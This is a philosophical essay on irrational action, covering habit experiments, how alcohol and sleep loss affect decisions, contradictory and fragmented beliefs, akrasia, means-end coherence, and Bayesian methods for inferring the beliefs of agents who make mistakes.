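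In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Heyes and Dickinson propose a criterion for attributing beliefs and desires to animals, based partly on whether an action changes when the animal's desires or the action's effects change. If a rat presses a lever because it wants food, making the food unwelcome should change how much it presses. If it also presses because it believes that pressing produces food, its behaviour should change when pressing stops producing food or begins to prevent it. They discuss an experiment in which a bowl of food moved away from chicks that walked towards it and came closer to chicks that walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, which suggests that their approach did not depend on a belief about what walking would achieve.

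By this criterion, the extensively trained rat's pressing is no longer due to a belief and a desire. The rat may still know that the lever delivers food, but that doesn't explain why it keeps pressing, because it certainly has not recovered its appetite. The view that control fails fits this case well.

*A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that overtrained humans, like overtrained rats, seem insensitive to both kinds of change. But the evidence about humans is much weaker. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, they knew of only one experiment in which extensive practice had made people less responsive to outcome devaluation. In that experiment, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two kinds of snack, then let each person eat one of the snacks until they'd had enough. People who trained for three days kept pressing for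 that snack more than those who trained for one.

De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce such an effect. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned them of a shock to one wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students cut their responses to that wrist's signal by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist still at risk, and extra practice made no significant difference to how well they distinguished the two. The second experiment used unpleasant noises and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. Again they largely stopped responding once a signal no longer mattered, and the group with the most practice adjusted no worse than the group with the least. The third compared responses practised 32 times with responses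 practised 160 times, and the last two repeated Tricomi's procedure.

These failures make it harder to assume that a familiar action must be a habit, in the sense that it continues when its outcome is no longer wanted. They do not show that people have no habits, because even 160 repetitions are few compared with the number of times a person drives home from work in ten years.

Some later experiments have succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had people play a phone game in daily life and found that longer training made them less responsive to outcome devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to remain responsive, even though they had practised more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a way to produce inflexible responses in about an hour, but the experimenters had to exclude about half of the participants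 in one version and about 30% in another. Nobody has yet shown that these responses resemble people's habits outside the laboratory.

Even when people do keep responding, the cause may not be habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that experimenters sometimes fail to make the outcome unwelcome enough. A person who would still like another crisp has a good reason to press for one. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, note that when someone presses for an outcome that has lost its value, her behaviour alone does not show whether she has a strong habit or is bad at keeping her goal in mind.

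*Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment in which Aukje Verhoeven and colleagues asked some people to plan what they would do on seeing a particular picture, and others to resolve not to press for a particular outcome. The first group made fewer errors. This suggests that people who made errors needed a link between their goal and the moment for acting on it more than they needed a firmer goal, which favours the view that they lost control rather than changed their intention. The same technique has had less success with established habits. In another experiment, it disrupted a response that people had practised for five days but did not stop people smoking.

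### What drink does

Claude Steele and Robert Josephs set out the best-known theory of how drink affects decisions in "Alcohol Myopia" (1990). They argued that alcohol reduces how much people can attend to and think about at once. The most prominent features of a situation still affect a drunk person, but less obvious ones, such as what may happen later, affect him less. So alcohol should matter most when something prominent encourages an act and something less prominent counts against it. The man at the kerb can see his car and feel the cold, but he can more easily overlook the possibility of an accident.

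In experiments published in 1995, Tara MacDonald, Mark Zanna and Geoffrey Fong applied the theory to drink-driving. Sober and intoxicated people disapproved about equally when asked about drinking and driving in general. When the questions included a tempting circumstance, such as having only a short distance to drive, intoxicated people disapproved less than sober people.

If alcohol had removed the belief that drunk driving is dangerous or wrong, it should also have changed the answers to the general questions. The results suggest that drunk people keep their general opinion but do not apply it to a case with something attractive about it. This counts against the simplest version of the first diagnosis, that the man no longer believes drunk driving is dangerous. But he may well have changed his mind about *this* drive. He may also have changed his intention, if the short distance has made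 him willing to drive.

The experiments do not support the view that alcohol makes people lose control of their actions, because nobody in them drove. MacDonald and her colleagues measured what people thought and what they were willing to do, and found that alcohol affected both. A drunk man who says he would drive a short distance, and then does so, is doing what he intends.

If the theory is right, alcohol could also make people more careful when a reason for caution is the most prominent thing in front of them. In an experiment reported in 2000, MacDonald and colleagues stamped the hands of people in a bar. Among those whose stamp read "AIDS KILLS", drunk people had more cautious intentions about sex without a condom than sober people did. This result is hard to explain if drink simply weakens self-control, and makes more sense if drink increases the influence of whatever a person notices.

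Research on alcohol and habit has limited relevance to the man because it mostly concerns people with a long-term drinking problem. *Bad habits–good goals?* found nine studies of habitual choice in people who were dependent on alcohol or at risk of it, and only two used outcome devaluation. In one of the two, the patients had gone without a drink for 12 days on average. *Intact corticostriatal control of goal-directed action in Alcohol Use Disorder* found that such patients adjusted normally when an outcome lost its value. Even a failure to adjust would tell us little about somebody who has just had eight beers.

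### A night without sleep

If any condition makes people act from habit rather than from their goals, tiredness seems a likely one. In 2017 Jie Chen and colleagues reported two experiments that appeared to show this. Boddez, Buabang and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep Deprivation Promotes Habitual Control over Goal-Directed Control*, describe the task and offer a different explanation.

Participants saw a box with a picture of a fruit on it and pressed left or right to open it. If they chose correctly, they saw another fruit inside and earned points. Later the experimenters told them that some of the fruits inside no longer earned points, and that they should leave those boxes alone. In the first experiment, people who had gone without sleep before learning the task pressed for the worthless fruits more often than people who had slept. In the second, people who lost sleep only between learning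 the task and the final test made no more of these errors than people who had slept.

Boddez and colleagues point out that people could earn all their points in the learning phase without noticing which fruit was inside which box. They suggest that the tired participants in the first experiment took in less of this information. When questioned, those participants did know less about what was in the boxes, but there was no such difference in the second experiment. So a participant who opened the wrong box may have been trying to earn points without knowing that the box no longer contained any.

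On this explanation, the participant never learned what she needed to know, so none of the four diagnoses is correct. She did not change a belief or an intention, her attitudes did not clash, and she did not lose control. The explanation also accounts for the difference between the two experiments, which is hard to explain if lack of sleep directly strengthens habits. But one negative result cannot rule out that lack of sleep has this direct effect in other tasks.

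Better evidence that tiredness weakens control comes from a simpler task. *Aerobic Exercise Alleviates the Impairment of Cognitive Control Ability* describes 30 healthy adults who had to respond to some pictures and hold back when they saw pictures of food. After a night without sleep, they more often failed to hold back. The rule was simple, so they had probably learned it. But they also missed more of the pictures they should have responded to, so some of their errors may have come from not paying attention.

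Tiredness may also make muddles more likely, because a person has to hold several things in mind at once to apply a general belief to the present situation. *The Common Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Human Long-Term Memory* lists experiments in which people were less accurate at remembering letters for a short time after 24 or 30 hours awake. However, an experiment with 44 people that used colours found no difference.

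In *Intention and Normative Belief*, Chislenko (2016) uses fatigue to explain people like the woman who stays in bed. On this account, she intends to get up, but a psychological obstacle hinders her intention, much as tiredness hinders someone trying to keep running. Chislenko discusses the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that effort uses up. Later evidence has weakened that theory. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, in which exerting self-control had almost no effect on later self-control. The comparison with fatigue does not depend on Baumeister's theory, and a woman who has slept badly may well find it harder to get up, but we should not assume that every failure of this kind comes from depleted willpower.

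### Why drink, fatigue and muddle need different explanations

These experiments used different tasks, so comparisons between them are rough, but they do not suggest that drink, fatigue and muddle all produce the same failure. Drink seems to narrow what people consider, which changes what they are willing to do. Lack of sleep makes it harder to learn things, keep them in mind and hold back a response. A sober, well-rested person can be muddled by an interruption, and many slips happen to people who are merely busy.

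The help that works should also depend on the cause of the irrational action. If the drunk man is attending only to the cold and the short distance home, reminding him that drunk driving is dangerous may achieve little, because he already agrees. A friend would do better to make the danger vivid, perhaps by showing him his breathalyser reading. If he walked to his car out of habit, leaving it at home would have helped. If he is in the driver's seat and intends to get out, but somehow does not, his friend could open the door and take his arm.

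More than one of these may be true of him, since by midnight he is tired as well as drunk, and he has driven home from many parties. But if drink affects him as it affected the people in MacDonald, Zanna and Fong's experiments, he will sincerely say that drunk driving is dangerous when his friend asks him about it in general. To find out what he thought when he got into the car, she would have to ask whether it is all right for him to drive two miles home on an empty road.

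## Whether a belief clashing with an intention is like two contradictory beliefs

Suppose the man answers that driving drunk is fine for two miles on an empty road. If he also believes that driving drunk is never safe, his beliefs are inconsistent. But suppose he answers that it is not fine, and drives anyway. His belief then clashes with his intention, which may or may not be the same kind of failing. Some philosophers think that a clash between a belief and an intention is really a clash between beliefs. If they are right, anyone who doubts that people can have contradictory beliefs should also doubt that people can have intentions that clash with their beliefs.

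### An appointment on 20 August

Stout's absent-minded man believes that he will be abroad for the second half of August, that he will keep an appointment at home on the 20th, and that he cannot do both. Stout's test for a belief is whether someone who isn't looking into it further does what would be rational if it were true. The man can pass this test for all three beliefs. He books a flight for the 16th and orders a leg of lamb for the 20th, and each of these acts depends on only one or two of the beliefs.

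The difficulty comes when somebody asks him where he will be on the 20th, because no answer would be rational if all three beliefs were true. Stout replies that his account does not have to cover this situation. To answer, the man has to think about the dates, and he will then find that one of his beliefs is false. So his beliefs are unstable, but he can hold them as long as nothing makes him put them together.

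Stout says the same about believing something impossible. A pupil who believes that 8² = 36 will write 36 wherever she sees 8². One might object that anything follows from an impossibility, so any behaviour would be rational if her belief were true. Stout answers that we can pretend that 8² is 36 without pretending that everything else is true too, as in a game of make-believe. If she notices that 6² is also 36, she can work out that 6 = 8, but by then she is reasoning about her belief and will give it up.

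Stout treats two contradictory beliefs differently. If we say that a man believes both that he will be abroad on the 20th and that he will not, Stout thinks we have said nothing about how the man will behave. No act would be rational if both beliefs were true, even in situations where he does no thinking. Stout accepts that a man may waver between the two beliefs, or give some credence to each. The man may also believe one thing while thinking that he ought to believe the opposite, and say the opposite to impress people. But if he acts on one belief in some situations and on its denial in others, Stout's account implies that he believes neither.

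Stout admits it may be more natural to say that such a man in some sense believes both. His case also differs very little from the August case. Anyone who believes he will be at home on the 20th needs only one easy inference to believe he will not be abroad. If the absent-minded man makes that inference while talking to his butcher, without thinking about his holiday, he still books the flight and orders the lamb. It would be strange if drawing one correct conclusion meant that he no longer had a belief about where he will be.

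### Nassau Street and the railway

We can say that he believes both things if his beliefs are fragmented. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis wrote that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He thought his beliefs were in overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment included the belief about the street, another the belief about the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and none contained all three beliefs. When he put the three beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

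On this account, one fragment can contain a man's belief that he will be abroad on the 20th, while another contains his belief that he will not. But no fragment contains the belief that he both will and will not be abroad. This explains why Stout finds it absurd to attribute a flat contradiction to anyone, while allowing the man to believe each half separately.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, applies the idea to all cases in which people can use information to guide some of their behaviour but not all of it. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give an example that involves no inconsistency. Many people cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they know how to spell "dreamt". Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind by which information is available for which purpose, instead of by a single list of beliefs. Egan accepts that fragmentationists still have to work out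 how to build such models and how to judge whether a fragmented person is rational.

In "Against Fragmentation" (2014), Aaron Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes puzzling behaviour in figurative terms and doesn't explain it. In *Believe It or Not* (2016), Thompson reports another objection, about people who believe something while also believing that they ought not to believe it. Some philosophers would rather call such a person simply irrational than divide her mind. Thompson notes that on the fragmentation account, a conflict between two fragments need not make the person irrational.

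That seems too lenient. If the absent-minded man writes both engagements in the same diary and never compares the pages, we can fairly criticise him, even if each page is consistent. Norby's objection, like the similar one to Davidson's divided mind, is weaker when we can say in advance what will activate each belief. If Lewis regularly gave one answer when walking along Nassau Street and another when waiting for a train, the fragments would help us predict his next answer.

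### Saying one thing and doing another

Contradictory beliefs may also seem to explain why people act against what they say. In one of Marley-Payne's examples, Ben hears that roadworks have closed the bridge he uses to get to work. He tells people he will have to go the long way round, but in the morning he sets off for the bridge and leaves himself no extra time. In another, a visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon sincerely says it will support her weight, but trembles until she gets off.

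The philosopher Tamar Gendler avoids attributing contradictory beliefs to such people by introducing a second kind of state, which she calls an alief. As Thompson explains, an alief is more primitive than a belief and is not conscious, but like a belief, it combines with what a person wants to produce behaviour. On Gendler's account, the visitor believes she is safe, and her trembling comes from an alief. Gendler's reason is that beliefs change immediately when the evidence changes. If the staff said the glass had cracked, the visitor would stop saying it was safe, but no assurance stops her trembling.

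Marley-Payne replies that what people say does not always follow the evidence either. A baseball fielder who sees the ball leave the bat cannot say where it will land, but he runs to the right place. A man called Rich says there is nothing wrong with eating meat, and nothing he hears about slaughterhouses changes that, though a visit to one would. Deliberation does not always help. Halberstadt and Levine found that basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting the result of a game did worse than those who did not. Marley-Payne concludes that we should tie belief to action instead of speech.

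Thompson is wary of adding new kinds of mental state, because we would soon have a great many if every puzzling piece of behaviour justified one. We already distinguish the judgements people make after considering something from the standing beliefs they have never put into words, and the two can conflict.

Marley-Payne's examples show that responding to evidence is not unique to speech, but they don't show that Ben believes the bridge is open. He would presumably turn round as soon as he remembered the roadworks, which suggests a slip. The visitor deliberately walked onto the glass, which agrees with what she says. Only her trembling seems to conflict with it, and she is not trembling to achieve anything. Marley-Payne's third example is harder to explain this way. Some white Americans sincerely say that black people are equally trustworthy but are less willing to hire them than white candidates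 with equally good CVs. Hiring is deliberate, and an employer may do it repeatedly. Such an employer plausibly has conflicting beliefs, whether or not we put them in separate fragments.

### Stout's comparison with akrasia

Stout thinks that akrasia raises the same problem as contradictory beliefs, and that the same solutions work for both. He is concerned with someone who believes that he should not have another drink and intentionally has one, rather than someone who forms an intention and later fails to act on it, since in that case something may simply have gone wrong in the meantime. On Stout's account, no behaviour can fit both the drinker's intention and his belief, because to intend to have the drink is to do what would be rational if having it were the thing to do, and to believe that he should not have it is to do what would be rational if it were not.

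So Stout reinterprets the belief. Perhaps the man means only that he should not have the drink according to other people's standards. Or perhaps he means his own standards, but is mistaken about what they are, either through an ordinary error or because he has a motive for the mistake. In both cases, he does not really believe that he should not have the drink.

This comparison depends on Stout's account of intention. If a person can intend something without treating it as the thing to do, the drinker has a judgement and an intention that don't contradict each other. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, gives a reason to think people can do this. He describes people who decide, against their better judgement, to get a bottle of rum at midnight, and then track down the one shop in town that will sell it to them. He calls this skill at pursuing ends one does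 not endorse "cleverness".

Such people are akratic, but their intentions and means-end beliefs fit together. They would be irrational in a further way if they intended to get the rum and knew they had to go to that shop to get it, but did not intend to go. Akrasia and means-end incoherence are therefore different failings, and an argument that one is really a clash between beliefs need not apply to the other.

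### From an intention to inconsistent beliefs

Cognitivists about means-end coherence, such as Gilbert Harman, Wallace and Kieran Setiya, argue that means-end incoherence is irrational because of the beliefs that come with it. In *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, Brunero tests this idea on a man who intends to travel to New York this afternoon but does not intend to buy a plane ticket. The derivation below assumes that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. E stands for travelling to New York and M for buying a ticket.

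1. He intends E.
2. He believes that he will do E only if he intends M.
3. He does not intend M.
4. Because he intends E, he believes that he will do E.
5. Because he is aware of his own intentions, he believes that he does not intend M.
6. So he believes "I will do E", "I will do E only if I intend M" and "I do not intend M".

The three beliefs in line 6 cannot all be true. Any two of them are consistent, as with the three beliefs about August.

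Line 4 rests on the disputed claim that people expect to do what they intend. Brunero's counterexample is a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he will manage it. Harman would say that this man intends only to *try* to lift the log. Brunero thinks this reply saves the claim but makes the derivation fail. Suppose the man believes he will lift the log only if he bends his knees, and he does not intend to bend them. He seems means-end incoherent. But he can try to lift the log with straight legs, so if he intends only to try, he has not failed to intend anything he thinks necessary for that.

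Wallace's version makes a weaker assumption, that people believe it is *possible* for them to do what they intend. The traveller then believes that he can go to New York, that he can go only if he intends to buy a ticket, and that he does not intend to buy one. Brunero objects that Wallace misdescribes the second belief, which is really that the traveller cannot both go to New York and not intend to buy a ticket. This is consistent with the other two beliefs. Similarly, if Hank is staying at home in Ohio this week, it can all be true that he can go to Nashville, that he cannot go there without going to Tennessee, and that he is not going to Tennessee.

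Brunero repairs the argument by assuming only that nobody intends to do what he is certain he will not do. The traveller believes that he does not intend to buy a ticket, and that unless he intends to buy one, he will certainly not get to New York. If he draws the obvious conclusion, he becomes certain that he will not go, and so no longer intends to. On this version, he has failed to draw a conclusion from his beliefs rather than contradicted himself. Brunero thinks that this is the best argument cognitivists have, but that it still does not explain why means-end incoherence is irrational.

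### Alice does not notice

All these versions assume that the person knows what he intends, and Michael Bratman and Brunero both point out that he may not. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, gives the example of Alice, who intends to pass a test and knows that she has to study for it. She does not intend to study, and has not noticed that she doesn't. Suppose that she also expects to pass. Her beliefs are then:

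- I will pass the test.
- I will pass the test only if I intend to study.

Her two beliefs are consistent, and if she thinks about them, she can validly infer that she intends to study. This new belief is false, because she still has no intention of studying, but it fits the other two. So her intention can clash with her means-end belief even when none of her beliefs clash with each other. Bratman thinks that failing to notice a gap in her plans does not excuse her.

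Conversely, Alice might intend to study but carelessly believe that she does not. Her beliefs are then inconsistent, but nothing is wrong with her intentions.

Wallace thinks such cases involve irrationality, because people can easily find out what they intend, and so a false belief about one's own intentions is itself irrational. If Alice went on sincerely believing that she intended to study, this belief would start to shape her plans, much as the intention would. Wallace doubts that an intention truly hidden from the person who had it would place any rational requirements on her. Someone with an unconscious intention to avenge a childhood slight, for example, does not seem irrational for taking no steps towards revenge.

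This answer does not go far enough. As Brunero argues, a belief about one's intentions is supposed to report what they are. If Alice finds that she does not intend to study, she is correct to believe that she does not. No requirement on her beliefs obliges her to start intending to. In *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, Brunero is more sympathetic to Wallace, and suggests that a cognitivist could accept that Alice is not irrational, since we would not call her means-end incoherent if she had no idea that she needed to study. But the cases differ because Alice, unlike a student who does not know that she needs to study, has something in her mind that calls for a plan.

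### The price of the ticket

Brunero asks how the traveller should resolve the conflict if he does notice that he has no intention of buying a ticket. If his only problem were inconsistent beliefs, he should follow the evidence. He can tell by introspection that he does not intend to buy a ticket, and he is sure that he needs one, so he should conclude that he will not be going to New York. Cognitivism therefore implies that people in this position should nearly always give up their ends. But the traveller could equally well decide to buy the ticket.

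He could also drop the trip because the fare is 900 dollars. The fare would be a good reason to give up an intention, but it is not evidence about anything he believes. Lewis had to look at a map or take a compass to the station to settle which way the railway ran, and could not settle it by asking which answer would save him money.

Cognitivists who think an intention is itself a belief, as Marušić and Schwenkler do, can reply that some beliefs about one's own future do depend on what is worth doing. The high fare would then be a reason to stop believing that one will go. But on this view intentions are a very unusual kind of belief, so the practical clash would still differ from Lewis's mistake. The derivation also leaves out akrasia. Brunero points out that nobody has used requirements on beliefs alone to explain why it is irrational not to intend what one believes one ought to do.

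### Aiming at two targets

Sometimes it even makes sense to have intentions that do not fit one's beliefs. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020) adapts Bratman's video game. The player has a gun in each hand and wins by hitting either of two targets, though she knows she cannot hit both. Suppose each shot has an independent 0.3 chance of hitting its target. Her chance of winning is then 0.3 if she shoots at only one target, but 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51, if she shoots at both.

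Some philosophers conclude that she can rationally intend to hit the left target and also intend to hit the right one. But she could not rationally hold the corresponding beliefs. If she believed that she would hit the left target and also that she would hit the right one, knowing that she could not hit both, at least one of those beliefs would have to be false, and she would gain nothing from holding them both.

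Núñez leaves open whether the player really has both intentions, and offers a rule that she would satisfy even if she did. The rule is that someone is irrational if they intend two things while believing that *intending* one would prevent them from achieving the other. The player does not believe that intending to hit one target would prevent her from hitting the other, because she may well miss. But if the left target were so easy that she was sure to hit it once she intended to, intending to hit it would ruin her attempt on the right one.

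The rule also handles an example of Brunero's. A farmer grows five kinds of fruit and each day takes four of them, chosen at random, to market. A shopper who knows this intends to buy apples, oranges, plums, pears and peaches. Each kind has a 0.8 chance of being there, so she can consistently think each purchase likely. Brunero still finds her five intentions irrational. But the farmer has already packed his van, and intending to buy peaches will not stop her from buying apples. If she means to buy whichever of the five she finds, she seems as sensible as the player.

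Uncertain beliefs create further exceptions. The woman who is still running for the 8.15 at 8.16 believes that she will miss it but intends to catch it. She would be inconsistent if she believed both that she would miss it and that she would catch it, but she is not irrational to run. The same can be true of beliefs about means. Suppose a wedding guest believes that only a taxi will get her to the church in time, but the fare is 150 pounds and there is a slight chance that the bus will make it. If she takes the bus, still intending to be on time, she meets the conditions for means-end incoherence, but her gamble may be quite reasonable. This assumes that "believes" does not mean "is certain".

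### Whether one must think that one's intentions matter

People are means-end incoherent only when they fail to intend a means that they think they must *intend*. Núñez explains why with an example from John Broome. A man intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and believes that he has to wake at six to do so. But his neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning, so he does not need to intend to wake then.

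Most philosophers accept Broome's conclusion that people are irrational in this way only if they believe that their intending the means would make a difference. Jian (2025), in *Practical Rationality and the Belief in the Efficacy of Intention*, thinks they have accepted it too quickly. If the donkey case shows this about means, the video game case should show that two conflicting intentions are irrational only if the person believes she will do whatever she intends. Jian thinks this makes rationality a matter of responding to the effects of one's own states of mind, rather than to the relations between actions, such as one action's ruling out another or being needed for it.

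The following case supports Jian. A man knows that he hardly ever carries out his plans. He intends to spend Saturday in Leeds and also intends to spend the same Saturday in Cardiff. His intentions do not lead him to believe that he will go to either city, and he does not think that intending to go to one would keep him from the other. But he still seems irrational, because he cannot carry out both plans, however unreliable he thinks he is.

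If Jian is right, conflicting intentions are in one way more like inconsistent beliefs than Núñez's rule suggests. The beliefs about August are inconsistent because nobody can be abroad and at home on the same day, whatever the man thinks his beliefs will lead him to do. But we would need another explanation of why the video game player is rational. Perhaps, as Bratman says, she only intends to hit one target or the other. That explanation would not apply to the man with two plans for Saturday, unless he had decided to go to one of the two cities but had not yet chosen which.

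### How far the parallel holds

Means-end incoherence is more like having the three beliefs about August than like believing an outright contradiction. Alice can go for weeks without a plan to study, as the absent-minded man can without comparing his engagements, and both will probably change something once they see the problem. This fits Worsnip's test, on which incoherent states tend not to last when the person is fully aware of having them all. But Alice's problem is partly that she lacks an intention. In this respect she is like someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, but has not concluded that the match is off.

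Intending to drive home and also intending not to would be the practical counterpart of holding two directly contradictory beliefs. Stout's reason for refusing to attribute contradictory beliefs applies here too, since no action could serve both intentions. But the drunk man, as described, does not have both intentions, and we can accept the description without attributing any contradictory beliefs to him.

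His beliefs are inconsistent as well only under further conditions. They cannot all be true if he expects to get home safely, is convinced that only the taxi will get him there safely, and knows that he does not intend to take it. But he may have no expectation either way, or he may not have noticed that he no longer means to take the taxi. And if he is akratic and sees clearly what he is doing, there may be nothing wrong with his beliefs.

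## How much an observer can infer when the agent makes mistakes

If people always acted sensibly on their beliefs, we could measure those beliefs quite precisely from their choices. The philosopher Frank Ramsey explained how in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. The drunk man's beliefs are harder to measure because we cannot tell from his act alone how much of it comes from his beliefs and how much from error. An observer who knows roughly how people go wrong can still learn something about what he believes, but the observer's knowledge of how people go wrong cannot come entirely from watching him.

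### Reading credences off choices

One of Ramsey's examples is a man at a crossroads who thinks he knows which road to take but is not certain. He sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. If the wrong road would add 40 minutes to his trip, and he would go at most ten minutes out of his way to ask, then a ten-minute detour takes as much time as asking saves him on average. So his credence that he has picked the wrong road is 10/40, or 0.25, and his credence that he has picked the right one is 0.75.

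The same reasoning works for bets. Suppose a woman is indifferent between getting X for certain and a bet that gives her Y if *p* is true and Z if it is false. If v(X) is how much she values X, her credence in *p* is:

(v(X) − v(Z)) / (v(Y) − v(Z))

A ticket pays £10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If an agent would sell it for £4 but not for less, her credence that it will rain is 0.4. This assumes that every pound is worth the same to her, which may be false. Ramsey therefore measured values first, using a proposition that she does not care about in itself and thinks as likely as not, such as that a coin will land heads. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A must exceed B in value by as much as C exceeds D. With enough such comparisons, an observer can construct a scale of her values, and then infer her credences from her bets on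 other propositions.

Measuring someone's credences is easier when we already know what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could infer these beliefs because they could reasonably assume the players were trying to win. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses an agent choosing between two treatments. Suppose a doctor thinks the first treatment cures half of all patients and the second cures only patients with a certain gene. If she prefers the second treatment once more than two thirds of her patients have the gene, she must think it cures 75% of the patients who have it, because 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5.

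All these methods work only if the person's choices are consistent. Suppose a man will pay £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and £6 for one that pays £10 if it doesn't. His credences are then 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1, and anyone who sells him both tickets makes £2 whatever the weather. If he has been drinking, he may pay £6 for the first ticket now and only £3 five minutes later. Ramsey's method then gives credences of 0.6 and 0.3, and we can't tell from these whether he changed his mind, misread the ticket or wasn't paying attention. Ramsey admitted that psychologists had discarded the theory of action behind his method, but he thought it was fairly close to the truth in the cases that interested him.

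### The cup in the left cupboard

We can allow for mistakes if we know how common they are. Someone wants a cup and opens the left of two cupboards. Beforehand, we gave a probability of 0.3 to her believing the cup was on the left and 0.7 to her believing it was on the right. To update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, we compare how likely she was to open the left cupboard under each belief.

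If she acts against her belief 2% of the time, she had a 0.98 chance of opening the left cupboard if she believed the cup was there, and a 0.02 chance if she believed it was on the right. The probability that she believed it was on the left is now:

(0.3 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.294 / 0.308 ≈ 0.95

If she is drunk and acts against her belief 30% of the time, it is:

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5

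In the first case, her act is 49 times as likely if she believed the cup was on the left as if she did not. In the second, it is only about 2.3 times as likely. If she acted against her belief half the time, we would learn nothing from her act, and our figure would stay at 0.3.

Usually we don't know how drunk someone is. Suppose we think this woman is equally likely to be sober or drunk. If she opens the left cupboard, the probability that she believed the cup was there rises from 0.3 to about 0.69. The probability that she is drunk also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.58, because we did not expect her to open that cupboard. A surprising act is therefore evidence of both a surprising belief and a mistake, and we have to work out how much to attribute to each.

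The kind of mistake she makes also matters. The calculation above assumes that she is equally likely to err in either direction, but when people slip, they usually do what they have done most often. Suppose she kept her cups on the left for ten years and now slips 30% of the time, always by opening the left cupboard. If she opens the left cupboard, the probability that she believes the cup is there rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.59. But if she opens the right cupboard, we can be certain that she believes the cup is there, because she never opens that one by mistake.

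Watching her again may not help either. If her drunken mistakes were independent, seeing her open the left cupboard three times would raise our figure to about 0.84. But if they come from an old habit, she may make the same mistake every time, and we would learn much less from the second and third times. The drunk man has driven home from many parties, so habit would explain his driving home again just as well as a belief that it was safe.

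### Planning in reverse

In "Action understanding as inverse planning" (2009), the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand one another by inverse planning, or working backwards from behaviour to goals. An observer has a rough idea of how someone with a certain goal would plan. She considers several possible goals, estimates how likely each would have been to lead to the behaviour she saw, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each goal is. According to Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, Baker later extended the method to infer goals and beliefs together, and its conclusions about agents moving around simple two-dimensional spaces were close to people's.

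In *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*, Persiani and Hellström give the example of a person who walks towards a locked door without first fetching the key. We infer that he thinks the door is open. Their computational method looks for the beliefs and goals that make the observed behaviour as rational as possible, so it resembles Dennett's intentional stance and has a similar weakness. If the man knows that the door is locked but has forgotten his key, the method will still tend to attribute to him a false belief about the door.

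Models of this kind usually allow for mistakes by making the agent's choices slightly random. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(α × value), where a larger α means fewer mistakes. If one of two possible steps is better by 2 units and α is 1, the agent takes the better step 88% of the time. If α is 0.125, it takes the better step only 56% of the time. Such an agent can choose the wrong step at random, but it never forms a bad plan and carries it out carefully.

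Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model agents that plan only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. They tested their model on a puzzle in which an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once, so an agent that uses a key too early may never reach the gem it wants. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten of these journeys, six of which involved detours or failure, and judged which gem the agent was after. The model's answers correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgements, compared with only 0.51 for a model in which agents plan perfectly but act with some randomness.

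Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two more kinds of mistake. An agent in their model can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, or do something it did not plan. Their first experiment used the gem puzzle again, with 18 people in the final analysis. In one journey, the agent wastes a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and gets stuck at the second. People inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could also see that it could no longer get there. The model with random actions instead shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

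In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell a word. When the agent spelled "paer", they inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The model with random actions gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 and 0.86 in the two experiments. It did slightly worse than simpler models when the agent's only mistakes were unplanned actions.

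People were much worse at saying what had gone wrong. When asked whether the agent had made a mistake, participants in Alanqary and colleagues' study noticed 81% of mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word puzzle. But they correctly identified unplanned actions as such only 20% of the time. So an observer can be right about what someone was trying to do without knowing whether he planned badly or did something he hadn't planned. This makes it harder to infer what the drunk man believed, because that depends on which kind of mistake he made.

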